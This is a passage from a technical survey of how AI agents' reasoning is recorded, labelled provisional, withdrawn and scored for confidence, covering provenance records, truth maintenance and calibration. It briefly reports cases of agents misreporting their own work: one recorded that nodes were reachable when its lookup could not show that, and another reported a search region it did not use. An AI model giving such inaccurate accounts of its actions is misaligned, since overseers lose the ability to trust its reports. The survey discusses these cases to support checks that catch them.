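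This example is weaker evidence than it appears. The measure gives 80% of the weight to changes in the answer's wording and 20% to changes in its citations, and "weak" means a score below a threshold that depends on the other documents' scores. The ten scores averaged 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so even the lowest was at least about 0.65. Removing almost any document evidently made the model reword its output. A useful test for an annotated record would have to check whether the conclusion changed, since "Allen is 99" and "Allen's age is 99" are the same result.

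Software can narrow the gap between declared and causal provenance by controlling what each step can read. Rosen and Rosen divide an agent's work into units and give each unit only its declared inputs. Each unit's identifier is computed from its specification, its inputs and the identifiers of the units before it, so a change in any of these changes the identifier and marks the result for recomputation. When they changed material irrelevant to a policy memo, their system left the memo untouched in every run, whereas ordinary agent loops rewrote it and often brought in the irrelevant material. A document missing from a unit's declared inputs can't have influenced that unit directly. However, the unit may not use every input it declares, and the model can always draw on what it learned in training.

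Other designs control what enters the record. In *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (Moghaddam, 2026), software accepts a claim only if it links to at least one approved source or carries the label "assumption", which a person must then approve. This prevents missing citations but not mistaken ones. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers the next step, when one agent passes a claim to another. Software checks that the output is well formed, that the support status, source and evidence match what the agent received, and that the list of earlier handlers is up to date, but it doesn't reassess the evidence. Each stage is also scored separately, which can hide losses along a chain. If 95% of claims pass at each of five stages and the failures are independent, only 77% pass all five.

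### Testing whether the cited evidence is enough

Karim and colleagues designed an audit of the link between a claim and its citations. It uses their structured format for written steps and works as follows:

1. A second model, the verifier, reads the full text and estimates the probability p₁ that the text supports the claim.
2. Software replaces the contents of the cited passages with a placeholder but keeps their labels and layout. The verifier reads this version and gives a new probability, p₀.
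3. The software calculates how much evidence the stated confidence c requires and how much the passages supply.
4. It flags the step if the passages supply less than the confidence requires.

Both amounts are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far one probability distribution is from another. For a claim that is either supported or not, the divergence between the probabilities a and b is

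D(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

and the two amounts are

required evidence = D(c ‖ p₀)

supplied evidence = D(p₁ ‖ p₀).

Suppose a model states a claim with confidence 0.9, and the verifier gives it a probability of 0.05 without the cited passages. The required evidence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.95) = 2.38 nats, or 3.43 bits. (The paper reports about 2.25 nats, which doesn't match its own formula.) If the passages raise the verifier's probability to 0.6, they supply 0.6 ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.95) = 1.14 nats. The step fails because this is less than half the required amount.

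When c and p₁ are both greater than p₀, the logarithms don't affect the verdict, because a step passes exactly when p₁ is at least c. The step in the example fails because 0.6 is less than 0.9, and it would also fail if p₀ were 0.01 or 0.5. The formula also doesn't account for whether the probability rose or fell. If a passage contradicts a claim and lowers its probability from 0.5 to 0.01, it supplies 0.64 nats, which is more than the 0.37 nats that a confidence of 0.9 requires, so the step would pass on the formula alone. The audit format guards against this by having the verifier also label each claim, with "contradicted" as one of the labels.

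In their tests, Karim and colleagues used a fixed target of 0.75 in place of the model's stated confidence. The results therefore show whether the audit can pick out reliable answers, but not whether it can catch a model that overstates its confidence. On an artificial task like their KEY1 experiments, with 2,048 tokens of filler, the answers were right in 99.5% of the traces that passed and 63.7% of those flagged. On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, the figures were 81% to 83% for passed traces and 59% to 62% for flagged ones, across three versions of the set-up. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers varied the target between 0.65 and 0.80.

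Passing the audit is thus a good sign, but being flagged means little. On QuALITY, only 21% to 25% of traces passed, and in the basic version the audit flagged nearly three quarters of the correct answers. The share that passes can also change abruptly. In another artificial test, none of 200 traces passed with 1,024 tokens of filler, while all 200 passed with 2,048. The verifier's average probability rose only from 0.73 to 0.84, but that took it past the target of 0.75.

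The audit tests declared provenance but not causal provenance, because it hides the passages only from the verifier. To test causal provenance, the researchers would have to hide the passages from the model that wrote the trace and have it repeat the step.

### Recording why an agent took a step

When an agent acts, people usually want to know its reason as well as its sources. Ordinary execution traces, the logs that monitoring software keeps of an agent's run, contain each tool call, the model's input and output text, and the time and cost. They are good for following a single run, but readers have to search the model's text for any reasons.

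*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C provenance model to record prompts, model calls and tool calls in one graph with the data they used and produced. In its example, an AI agent chooses a setting for each layer printed by a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, an engineer can follow the links back to the prompt, simulation results and sensor readings, and forward to the later layers that the choice affected. The researchers demonstrated this on an imitation of the workflow while the real one was still under development. The graph leads the engineer to the model's response, but the engineer still has to find the reason for the choice in that response.

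In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose giving reasons their own fields in what they call an Agent Execution Record. Their example is an agent that investigates why programs can't connect to a database.

| Part of the record | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Trigger, model and prompt versions, authority, retrieved documents | A support ticket about failed connections |
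| Plans | Numbered versions, each with its rationale and the step that prompted a revision | Plan 2 replaces plan 1 after step 2 |
| Steps | Intent, tool calls, observation, inference | Step 2 finds that node 3 isn't accepting connections |
| Verdict | Conclusion, confidence, evidence chain, rejected alternatives | Node 3 ran out of memory, based on steps 2, 3 and 4 |
| Metadata | Duration, cost, result of an independent check | |

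Within a step, the intent is the reason for the action, the observation is what the agent concluded from the tool's output, and the inference is how that conclusion affects its strategy. The evidence chain leaves out step 1, which found nothing wrong with the network's name lookup. The record thus separates the agent's actions from the evidence for its verdict, much as PROV-DM separates use from derivation.

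Vispute and Kadam argue that software can't, in general, reliably reconstruct these fields after a run, even from every word the model wrote, though they don't claim that reconstruction is logically impossible. They want a uniform record that lets engineers compare thousands of runs, for example to count how often an agent changes its plan after the first step. They give three premises.

The same action can have different reasons. A model may check the part of the database that accepts connections because it is working through the system layer by layer, or because the error message contained a code that points there. The tool call is identical in both cases, and the model may not have written its reason down, or may have made one up afterwards. A field marked "intent" can record the reason, but a model that invents reasons in free text can also invent them there. Asking for the intent helps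 only if the model writes it before acting, because it then becomes part of the model's input and can influence the action.

They also argue that a tool's output doesn't contain its interpretation. The tool reported that nodes 1 and 2 were working and node 3 was not. The agent concluded that this explained the failed connections, and a program that extracts such conclusions from the surrounding text will make mistakes. That is true, but the strength of the premise depends on how many, which the paper doesn't measure. A capable language model might make few, and the agent can also make mistakes when it fills in the observation itself.

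Vispute and Kadam's remaining premise is that how models express inferences varies with the model, its settings and the prompt, so inferences extracted from 1,000 runs would be uneven and incomplete. A fixed set of fields ensures that every run has an entry for the inference, but it doesn't make the entries comparable. They list differences in style between model families, and plausible but empty annotations, among the risks of their approach. Together, the premises are a good argument for collecting reasons during the run, when fewer go missing, but they give little ground for thinking that the collected reasons are truer.

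Vispute and Kadam acknowledge this weakness. The agent fills in the fields, so they contain its own report of its reasoning. They compare the fields to doctors' case notes, which are also self-reported and still useful for review. In their own example, the agent looked up a network name in step 1 and received three addresses. It recorded that all three were responding, and its verdict later ruled out a network fault, saying step 1 had found all nodes reachable. A name lookup doesn't contact the addresses it returns, so step 1 couldn't have shown that the addresses were responding or that the nodes were reachable.

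The proposal includes an independent check on the agent's actions. Three programs outside the agent's control log its requests to tools, its system commands and its changes to files. After the run, another program compares these logs with the agent's record and calculates a score from 0 to 1. It looks for actions that the agent left out or invented, and for differences in the tool or the input. In one case, an agent reported a search in the Montreal region when its request had gone to Ashburn. The logs can't confirm what the agent intended or inferred, but they can contradict its account, for instance if it claims to have ruled out a name-lookup fault but never ran a lookup.

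Vispute and Kadam had tried the approach on one agent that diagnoses technical faults and had yet to test it more broadly. They planned to have experts rate the stated intent of 50 randomly chosen steps, and to check whether experts agree more often with verdicts that have a higher confidence value.

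## Marking a result as provisional, and withdrawing it

The sample record for the ages problem labels three of its four entries "provisional", but there are four reasons a result might not be final, and each calls for a different response.

| Why the result isn't final | In the ages problem | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The computation is unfinished | A model that would later answer 109 answers 99 when interrupted | More computation |
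| The result depends on an assumption | One share is 9 years, if the total of 162 is right | Confirming or correcting the total |
| Nobody has checked the result | The model has multiplied 11 by 9 only once | A second calculation |
| The result answers a different question | Allen is 99 now | A further step that uses it |

The last case is the mistake in the *LEMMA* solution that stopped at Allen's present age, and rechecking the arithmetic doesn't reveal it. If a record labels all four cases "provisional", a reader who takes the word to mean "unchecked" may verify that 11 × 9 is 99 and then mark 99 as final.

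"Checked" needs a definition too. *AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger for AI research agents that distinguishes four checks on a piece of evidence: whether its files match their stored fingerprints, whether the program run that produced it succeeded, whether software can recalculate the reported number from the files, and whether the experiment is a valid test of the claim. Software handles the first three. Evidence that passes at least one of these three and fails none gets the label "provenance verified", so the label doesn't mean that the experiment was a valid test of the claim.

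The core of the same project's ledger has no "provisional" label, but a companion program uses that label for claims whose evidence someone has observed or checked but not yet verified. Kumar and colleagues kept the two sets of labels separate because they don't correspond exactly.

### Interim results and output channels

Streaming speech recognition systems transcribe while a person is still speaking, so their early guesses often change. Google's Speech-to-Text service attaches a field called "is_final" to each result. The result may change while the field is false, but once it is true, the service sends no more guesses for that stretch of audio.

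The service also reports stability, which estimates the chance that the recogniser won't change an interim result, and confidence, which estimates the chance that the words are right. In streaming, Google provides stability only for interim results and confidence only for final ones. In the documentation's example, the first guess at a line from *Hamlet* is "tube", with a stability of 0.01. A later response contains "to be" with a stability of 0.9 and "or not to be" with 0.01. The final result, "to be or not to be", has a confidence of 0.92.

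"Final" here means only that the service has stopped revising the transcript. A recogniser that always mishears a certain name will produce a final transcript that is stable but wrong. Likewise, a reasoning model may give the same wrong answer, such as 99, every time someone interrupts it, so software that uses provisional answers to decide when to stop can stop on a wrong one.

Some language models use separate output channels for reasoning and answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss models write in a format called Harmony, which has an "analysis" channel for the chain of thought, a "commentary" channel mainly for tool calls, and a "final" channel for the user. An application can hide the first two channels from the user. However, a channel labels a whole passage, not individual results. If the model writes "One share is 9, so Allen is 99 now and will be 109" in the final channel, all three numbers have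 the same label.

OpenAI also instructs developers to remove old analysis from the model's input after the model has given its final answer. Any intermediate result that the answer doesn't repeat is then unavailable in the next round, along with any doubts the model expressed about it. The final channel may also contain reasoning. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a test for models that continue reasoning there after software has cut their trace short, which searches the channel for leftover reasoning markers and wording typical of reasoning.

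### What a label achieves without enforcement

Labeling a result as provisional has no effect if a summary omits the label or a later step ignores it. Checks at the handoff between agents can catch some omissions, but they don't show whether the receiving model acts on the label.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built a memory system for agents that labels each stored item "active", "needs verification", "historical only" or "superseded". If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the old address becomes superseded, and restaurant suggestions based on it need to be checked again. The researchers tested the system on 100 cases, each with six memories, one new fact and three questions: one about the present, one about the past, and one that wrongly assumed the old fact was still true.

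With the full system, the model made 3 errors on the 100 questions with a false assumption. The researchers then removed the component that compared each question with the superseded facts and warned the model of any conflict. The model still received the memories with their labels but made 50 errors, so the labels alone weren't enough. The experiment can't separate the effect of detecting the conflict from the effect of supplying the current fact, because the component did both.

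A stricter approach is to have software block the use of any result with the wrong status. Kumar and colleagues' ledger blocks export of a manuscript if any statement in it rests on a claim that has lost its support. They tested part of this process on 13 real corrections to scientific software, including one that changed a predicted probability from 0.70 to 0.21. The ledger's companion program flagged the outdated reference in all 13 cases and cleared the flag once the new result was in place. However, the developers had written the links between evidence and claims themselves, so the test gives little evidence of whether an agent would have recorded them.

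### Truth maintenance

AI researchers worked out how to withdraw results long before language models existed. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a program that runs alongside a reasoner and stores each conclusion the reasoner draws as a node, with one or more justifications.

A typical justification has two lists of nodes, an in-list and an out-list. It is valid if every node on the in-list is currently labeled "in" and every node on the out-list is currently labeled "out". A node is labeled "in" if it has at least one valid justification, and "out" if it has none. The label "out" means only that the system has no current reason to believe the conclusion, which may still be true.

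When a premise fails, the system relabels the nodes as follows:

1. It labels the premise "out".
2. It follows the stored justifications forward to find every conclusion that depends on the premise, directly or through other conclusions.
3. For each of these, it looks for a justification that is still valid. It ignores circular support, in which two conclusions justify only each other.
4. It labels the conclusion "in" if it finds such a justification and "out" if it doesn't.

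Suppose someone corrects the total in the ages problem from 162 to 180.

| Conclusion | Justification | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are 18 shares | ratio 7 to 11 | in | in |
| One share is 9 years | 18 shares; total of 162 | in | out |
| Allen is 99 now | Allen's 11 shares; one share is 9 | in | out |
| Allen will be 109 | Allen is 99; ten years | in | out |
| One share is 10 years | 18 shares; total of 180 | not yet derived | in |
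| Allen is 110 now | Allen's 11 shares; one share is 10 | not yet derived | in |
| Allen will be 120 | Allen is 110; ten years | not yet derived | in |

The figure of 18 shares still holds because it depends only on the ratio. The next three conclusions lose their only justification. The maintenance system can't compute the new values, so the reasoner calculates 180 ÷ 18 = 10, 11 × 10 = 110 and 110 + 10 = 120. The old nodes stay in storage, so if the correction turns out to be a mistake, the system can label them "in" again without repeating the arithmetic.

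The out-list is for conclusions that depend on something being absent, a case provenance polynomials handle poorly. In the refund dispute, the conclusion that the customer qualifies could have the policy and the photo on its in-list and "the shop has already paid" on its out-list. The conclusion would then hold until a record of a payment turned up.

Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) describes a system that stores the smallest sets of assumptions from which each conclusion follows, instead of labelling the conclusion "in" or "out". Here R is the ratio, T is the total of 162, U is the total of 180, and the ten years are treated as fixed. The system builds each result's set by combining the sets of its inputs. The 18 shares depend on {R}, so dividing 162 by 18 gives a result that depends on {R, T}. The results 9, 99 and 109 all have the set {R, T}, while 10, 110 and 120 have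 {R, U}.

T and U can't both be true, so the system records {T, U} as a "nogood" and discards any set that contains both. To get the answer for a total of 180, a user selects R and U and reads the conclusions that depend on no other assumptions. No labels have to change, and both answers remain available for comparison. But the number of sets can grow very quickly, since 20 assumptions have more than a million possible combinations.

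Both systems can also use a contradiction to narrow down an error. Suppose a birth certificate, B, implies that Allen is 99 now. The conclusion "Allen is 99" then has a second source of support and survives the correction of the total, but it conflicts with the new value of 110. The set {R, U, B} becomes a nogood, so at least one of the ratio, the new total and the certificate must be wrong, though the logic alone doesn't determine which. Doyle's system traces a contradiction back to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one, a procedure called dependency-directed backtracking.

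### What carries over to AI agents

Kumar and colleagues compare their ledger with both classical systems part by part.

| Classical part | Counterpart in the ledger |
|---|---|
| A justification, or a set of assumptions | A set of evidence that is jointly enough for a claim |
| Several justifications for one conclusion | Several alternative sets of evidence |
| Relabelling after a premise fails | A claim becomes "stale" if no complete set survives |
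| Out-lists | None |
| Nogoods and backtracking | None; contradictory evidence makes a supported claim "contested" |
| Several sets of assumptions side by side | None |

When a correction affects several entries, the ledger also applies all of it or none of it. Later edits to the history leave traces. Anyone who wants to reuse rejected evidence has to create a new entry for it.

The part that carries over works well. In a test of 3,600 simulated corrections, versions of Doyle's and de Kleer's classical systems identified the affected results correctly every time, and the ledger did so 3,551 times. The ledger's 49 errors came from details of its programming.

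Getting the justifications is much harder. Doyle's system got them from a reasoner built to report every inference, whereas the ledger depends on a person, a program or a language model to declare what each claim rests on. When the researchers deleted 5% of the links from simulated records, 17.2% of the manuscript statements that should have been withdrawn remained. Adding false links had a similar effect, because a false link can look like an alternative source of support. With 10% false links, 23.4% of the invalid statements remained. The figure rose to 57.1% when the record listed all jointly necessary pieces of evidence as alternatives.

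These percentages depend on how the researchers designed the simulated records, but the difficulty is general. In another simulation, the ledger's own error measure stayed at zero no matter how many links were missing. A record can therefore look perfectly consistent because it omits the dependencies that would expose a problem.

### How language models react when a premise fails

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters could work out the consequences when told that a premise had failed. In one task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidates A, B and C scored 7, 9 and 5, and B had priority. After the model chose B, the researchers withdrew the priority and asked again. B was still the right choice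 because it had the highest score, as in half of the cases. In the other half, a different candidate had the highest score, so the answer had to change.

The models' first answers were all correct. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer had to change but only 46.7% of the time when it had to stay the same. Qwen3-14B was right every time the answer had to change and 17% of the time when it had to stay the same. It apparently treated the loss of one reason as an instruction to change its answer. A model that does this might discard the 18 shares along with the 9 when told that the total was wrong.

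Writing out brief reasoning before the second answer raised the average from 46.7% to 74.5%. Some models still went wrong by excluding the candidate who had lost priority instead of comparing all three scores. Two sets of logic problems showed the same imbalance, with models right more often when the answer should change than when it should stay. A set about tracking changing situations showed the reverse, with 56.4% right when the answer should change and 64.5% when it should stay. The models had also made many mistakes on these three sets before the withdrawal, so not every later error was a failure to revise.

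Instructing models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on the unchanged answers by 3.2 percentage points on average. Training on examples produced average gains of 32 to 53 points on tasks of the same kind. But models trained on the priority task improved by only 2 to 6 points on the others, so they may have learned the pattern of the task more than a general way to reassess evidence.

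Longer documents are harder still. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) tests 16 systems on fictional criminal, medical and financial case files of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Some questions ask which conclusions lose their support when a piece of evidence fails and which still have independent support. Across all six types of question, no system got more than 22.4% right. Giving the models the true dependency graph instead of the narrative raised this to 54.6%. Even then, their accuracy at reconstructing chains of evidence fell from 100% for chains of three or four links to 50% for chains of ten.

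*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software to trace what each claim in a conversation depends on. A language model translates each statement into operations such as "observe" and "revise". The software then updates a map of the dependencies and labels each claim "active", "weakened", "abandoned" or "resolved". It checks a new statement by following the links back, and accepts it only if everything it depends on is active or resolved. The software treats every listed support as necessary, so an independent set of supports for the same conclusion needs its own entry.

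The researchers tested this tracing on 64 scenarios based on the RECON case files, using the true links. The software found exactly the affected steps in all 64 scenarios, but in only 13 when it followed just direct links. The language model GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it received only the relevant chain, and 61 when it received an outline of the full case. The software's main advantage on this test was therefore that it needs no model call and takes less than a microsecond per query on conversations of up to 2,000 turns.

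The system helped more when old and new facts were mixed. In one benchmark, later facts replaced 35% to 40% of the earlier ones. Five models correctly answered 46% to 95% of questions about a single current fact with ordinary retrieval, which supplied both old and new facts, and 94% to 98% with the map. On questions that combined several facts, accuracy rose from 4–13% to 64–74%. In long general conversations, the average score rose only from 0.202 to 0.249 where a premise had changed, and there was no clear difference where none had.

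### Withdrawing memories without losing history

A withdrawn result may still be the right answer to a question about the past. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a system that used a language model to rewrite outdated memories in place correctly answered only 42% of questions about earlier facts. Their own system, which kept the old text and changed its label, answered all of them correctly.

They also tested what happens when a change of status doesn't spread to dependent memories. Errors rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). The benchmark was small enough that the model usually saw the new fact anyway, so the test may understate the benefit of spreading the change. The researchers supplied all the links, and every case had the same chain of three memories. None included a dependent memory that should have survived on other evidence, which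 Park and his co-authors' models handled badly.

An agent that rejoins a team after an absence has many memories to check at once. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent whose saved itinerary names a hotel that its teammates have since replaced. TRACE admits each saved item only after checking that it is authorised, current, applicable to the task and linked to a source, rather than restoring the agent's whole memory or starting again from nothing.

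In one test, the old information was still valid in half of the cases and outdated in the rest. Restoring everything brought back outdated information, while a full reset lost all the valid information. TRACE kept 93% to 98% of the valid information and rejected 98% to 99% of the outdated information. Even so, a full reset produced slightly more correct answers than TRACE with two of the three models tested.

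TRACE helped when a change was implicit, for example when a new destination made a train recommendation useless although no later message mentioned the train. It brought no consistent benefit when an update explicitly replaced an old fact. On a benchmark of implicit changes, its accuracy was 52% with one model and 89% with another, against 30% and 70% for the best alternative in the main test. On a subset of these cases, a system that reorganised its memory whenever new information arrived scored 81% against TRACE's 59%, but used four times as many tokens.

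### When the error has already had effects

Withdrawing the statement that one share is 9 years affects only other statements. An agent's mistake may also have changed a database or sent an email, and correcting the record doesn't reverse that. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents that had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan. They froze 319 runs after an agent had stored a wrong value. They then edited the agent's history in different ways and let two other models continue. Every continuation started with the wrong value still in the grid. They measured how many of the next few unfinished or wrong squares held the right value at the end.

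| What the model saw | Correct squares |
|---|---|
| The original history | 50% |
| A history rewritten as if the agent had stored the right value | 44% |
| The original history with a neutral note | 51% |
| The original history with a note giving the error and the right value | 66% |

The models did worse with the rewritten history than with the uncorrected one, even though the rewritten history contained the right value. They may have treated the square as finished, but that doesn't explain the losses in other squares, which made up most of the total. The comparison with the truthful note is also imperfect, because the note came from the user and the rewritten step appeared to be the agent's own. In addition, 71% of the continuations reached the 24-step limit.

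In a further experiment, a note that identified the wrong action and value without giving the right one had no clear effect. A note containing only the right value produced most of the full note's benefit. An entry labelled "withdrawn" may therefore be of little use to the next model unless it links to a replacement.

None of these conditions simply deleted the error, but Pakhomov and colleagues cite a study by Gumaan that tested this with much smaller models. When the failed step was removed from their history, the models repeated it more often than under any other condition, and they did not complete more tasks.

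Withdrawing a result that is still in effect can cause the opposite problem. In a second set of tasks, Pakhomov and his co-authors edited the receipt for a change to a database. When the change had not taken effect, a false success message reduced the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When it had taken effect, a false failure message reduced the share from 49% to 38%. If the change had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after the false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message.

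## What a confidence value measures and how it is obtained

In the sample record for the ages problem, "Allen is 99 now" has a confidence value of 0.97, defined as the probability that the conclusion is true. Researchers also use such values to mean at least four other things, and a step can score high in one sense and low in another. The table compares three steps a model might write on the ages problem.

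| What the value estimates | "Allen is 110 now", after misreading the total as 180 | "162 is an even number" | "Allen is 99 now", from a model that tends to stop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step follows from its premises | High | High | High |
| Its conclusion is true | Low | High | High |
| The model would write it again | High | Low | High |
| It contributes to a correct answer | Low | Low | High |
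| The final answer will be correct | Low | High | Low |

"Allen is 110 now" is a valid step from a false premise, since it would be true if the total were 180. A checker would accept the step if judging only the reasoning, but reject it if judging the facts. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test for software that checks mathematical solutions, follows the practice of competitions and counts every step derived from an earlier mistake as incorrect. The model would almost certainly write 110 again if it restarted with the misread total still in its text, but it might read the total correctly if it restarted from the question.

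Whether a step contributes to a correct answer can depend on what the model does next. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPRM* that some steps look useful only in hindsight, such as an apparently mistaken detour that leads the model to the right approach. A confidence value that measures this contribution may therefore have to change after later steps, even though the step itself stays the same.

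### Calibration and ranking

A method of assigning confidence values is calibrated if, among results marked p, a share p is right:

Pr(right | confidence = p) = p.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that measuring the calibration of steps requires first choosing what counts as success for a step.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts results into groups, called bins, by their confidence values. In each bin b, it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right results, and then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of results n_b in each bin:

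ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |average confidence in b − share right in b|.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each confidence value c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (c − y)².

Suppose a method assigns a confidence of 0.9 to five results, four of which are right, and 0.6 to another five, two of which are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. The Brier score is (4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225.

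Researchers use a third number, the AUROC, to measure how well the method ranks right results above wrong ones, which the other two don't measure directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right result has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong result. The right one has the higher value in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

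| Values assigned to the ten results | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| The same values squared, 0.81 and 0.36 | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every result | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

Squaring the values greatly improves their calibration without changing their ranking. Giving every result a 0.6 produces perfect calibration, because six of the ten are right, but doesn't help identify the four that are wrong. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, warn that a method can get a good expected calibration error (ECE) by always returning the average.

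A good ranking is enough for choosing the best of several candidate steps, but calibration matters when the number itself guides a decision. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and an engineer wants a 95% chance of at least one right answer. The engineer needs log(0.05) / log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up, which is 5 if p is 0.5 and 14 if p is 0.2. An engineer who relies on an estimate of 0.5 when the true value is 0.2 will stop after five attempts, with only a 67% chance of having a right answer.

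### Token probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so the cheapest confidence value is an average of these. A common choice is the geometric mean over the L tokens of a step:

c = exp((1/L) Σ ln pᵢ).

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.71. The method requires access to the token probabilities but almost no extra computation.

A confidence value computed from token probabilities mostly reflects how likely the model is to write the same words again. If a model is equally likely to write "Allen is 99 now" and "Allen's current age is 99", the two wordings split the probability, and each gets a lower value than the conclusion should have. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable* that token probabilities reflect fluency and familiar patterns more than valid deduction.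 A wrong step that looks routine can therefore get a higher value than a valid step that looks unusual.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced a measure called DeepConf that also takes account of the tokens the model didn't choose. At each position, it uses the k most probable tokens:

C = −(1/k) Σ ln P(j).

A high C means high confidence. When one token has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, which the minus sign makes positive. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01 give C = 2.31, while two probabilities of 0.5 give C = 0.69. C can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability and must be converted before a record can use it as a confidence value.

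Fu and colleagues averaged C over windows of up to 2,048 tokens and used the averages to choose among 512 traces for the same problem. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 97.0% right with an ordinary majority vote. Accuracy rose to 99.9% when only the 10% of traces with the most confident endings voted and more confident traces got more weight. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. The windows are also too long to measure confidence in individual entries, since a 2,048-token window is about twice as long as the whole trace that Qwen3-32B wrote for the ages problem.

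DeepConf can also score a trace by its least confident window. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested this score on 8,000 traces from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem. The score's AUROC was 0.585 on competition problems and 0.625 on GSM8K, while preferring shorter traces gave 0.715 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length could explain, its AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

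The reason is largely statistical. Confidence drifts slowly up and down during a trace and has more chances to drift low in a longer one, so the lowest window of a long trace tends to have lower confidence even when the reasoning is sound. Mallappa tested only one small model, and the competition figures come from 31 problems, so the result may not hold for the larger models in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Mallappa also found that confidence drops sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovers within about 50 tokens, whether the final answer is right or wrong, so a brief dip is a sign of hesitation and only weak evidence of an error.

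Token probabilities can also show which answer a model favours partway through a multiple-choice question. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, cut finished traces after each step, added a request for the answer, and read the network's score z for each option. The probability of option j is

q(j) = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k),

where the sum runs over all the options. Each cut takes one pass through the network and generates no text. The researchers averaged the probabilities of the option the model eventually chose, giving later steps more weight. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMLU, a large set of academic questions, this average had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.54 for a measure based only on the final output.

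A single reading may be much less informative. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) took similar readings from reasoning models and found an AUROC of about 0.52 when 95% of the trace was complete and 0.58 at its end. All these readings measure the model's support for a final answer, not whether the step just before the cut is true.

### Agreement among continuations

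Software can also give a model the text up to a certain step, let it continue N times with some randomness, and count how many continuations agree. If Z agree, the confidence value is Z/N. The software doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it must be able to make the model continue from a chosen text.

The meaning of Z/N depends on what the software compares. If it checks whether the next conclusion is the same each time, the value estimates how likely the model is to write the same step again. If it compares final answers, the value measures how consistently the model reaches the same answer. If it checks final answers against an answer key, the value estimates the probability that a continuation ends correctly, which Park and colleagues call the success probability. Since a key is rarely available in real use, researchers mainly use this version to train and test other methods.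 Success probability also depends on which model continues, because a strong model may correct the misreading of the total as 180 when a weak one does not.

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complete each partial solution five times and measured disagreement with the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a),

where p(a) is the share of completions that give answer a. If four completions give 109 and one gives 99, agreement is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.50. If all five agree, the entropy is 0.

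On 300 GSM8K problems, the procedure took about 1,500 tokens per problem, compared with 235 for an ordinary solution. Agreement after the first step barely predicted whether the final answer would be right (AUROC 0.547). Five completions also give only a rough estimate. If the true rate of agreement is 0.8, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5) = 0.18, and reducing it to 0.04 takes 100 completions. More completions don't help detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

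### Probes on hidden states

Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe on the model's hidden states to predict whether a reasoning step was true. Each pair of training examples was identical except for the last step, which was true in one and false in the other. In a pair about whether coral is an animal or a plant, the true step was that coral polyps catch plankton with their tentacles, and the false step was that they photosynthesise using yellow algae.

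They first trained a small classifier on each attention head, a component of a layer that passes information between token positions. The best heads distinguished true from false steps with up to 85% accuracy. The researchers then joined the outputs of the most accurate heads into one list of numbers, v, and trained a predictor of the form

c = σ(W·v + b),

where W and b are learned weights and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

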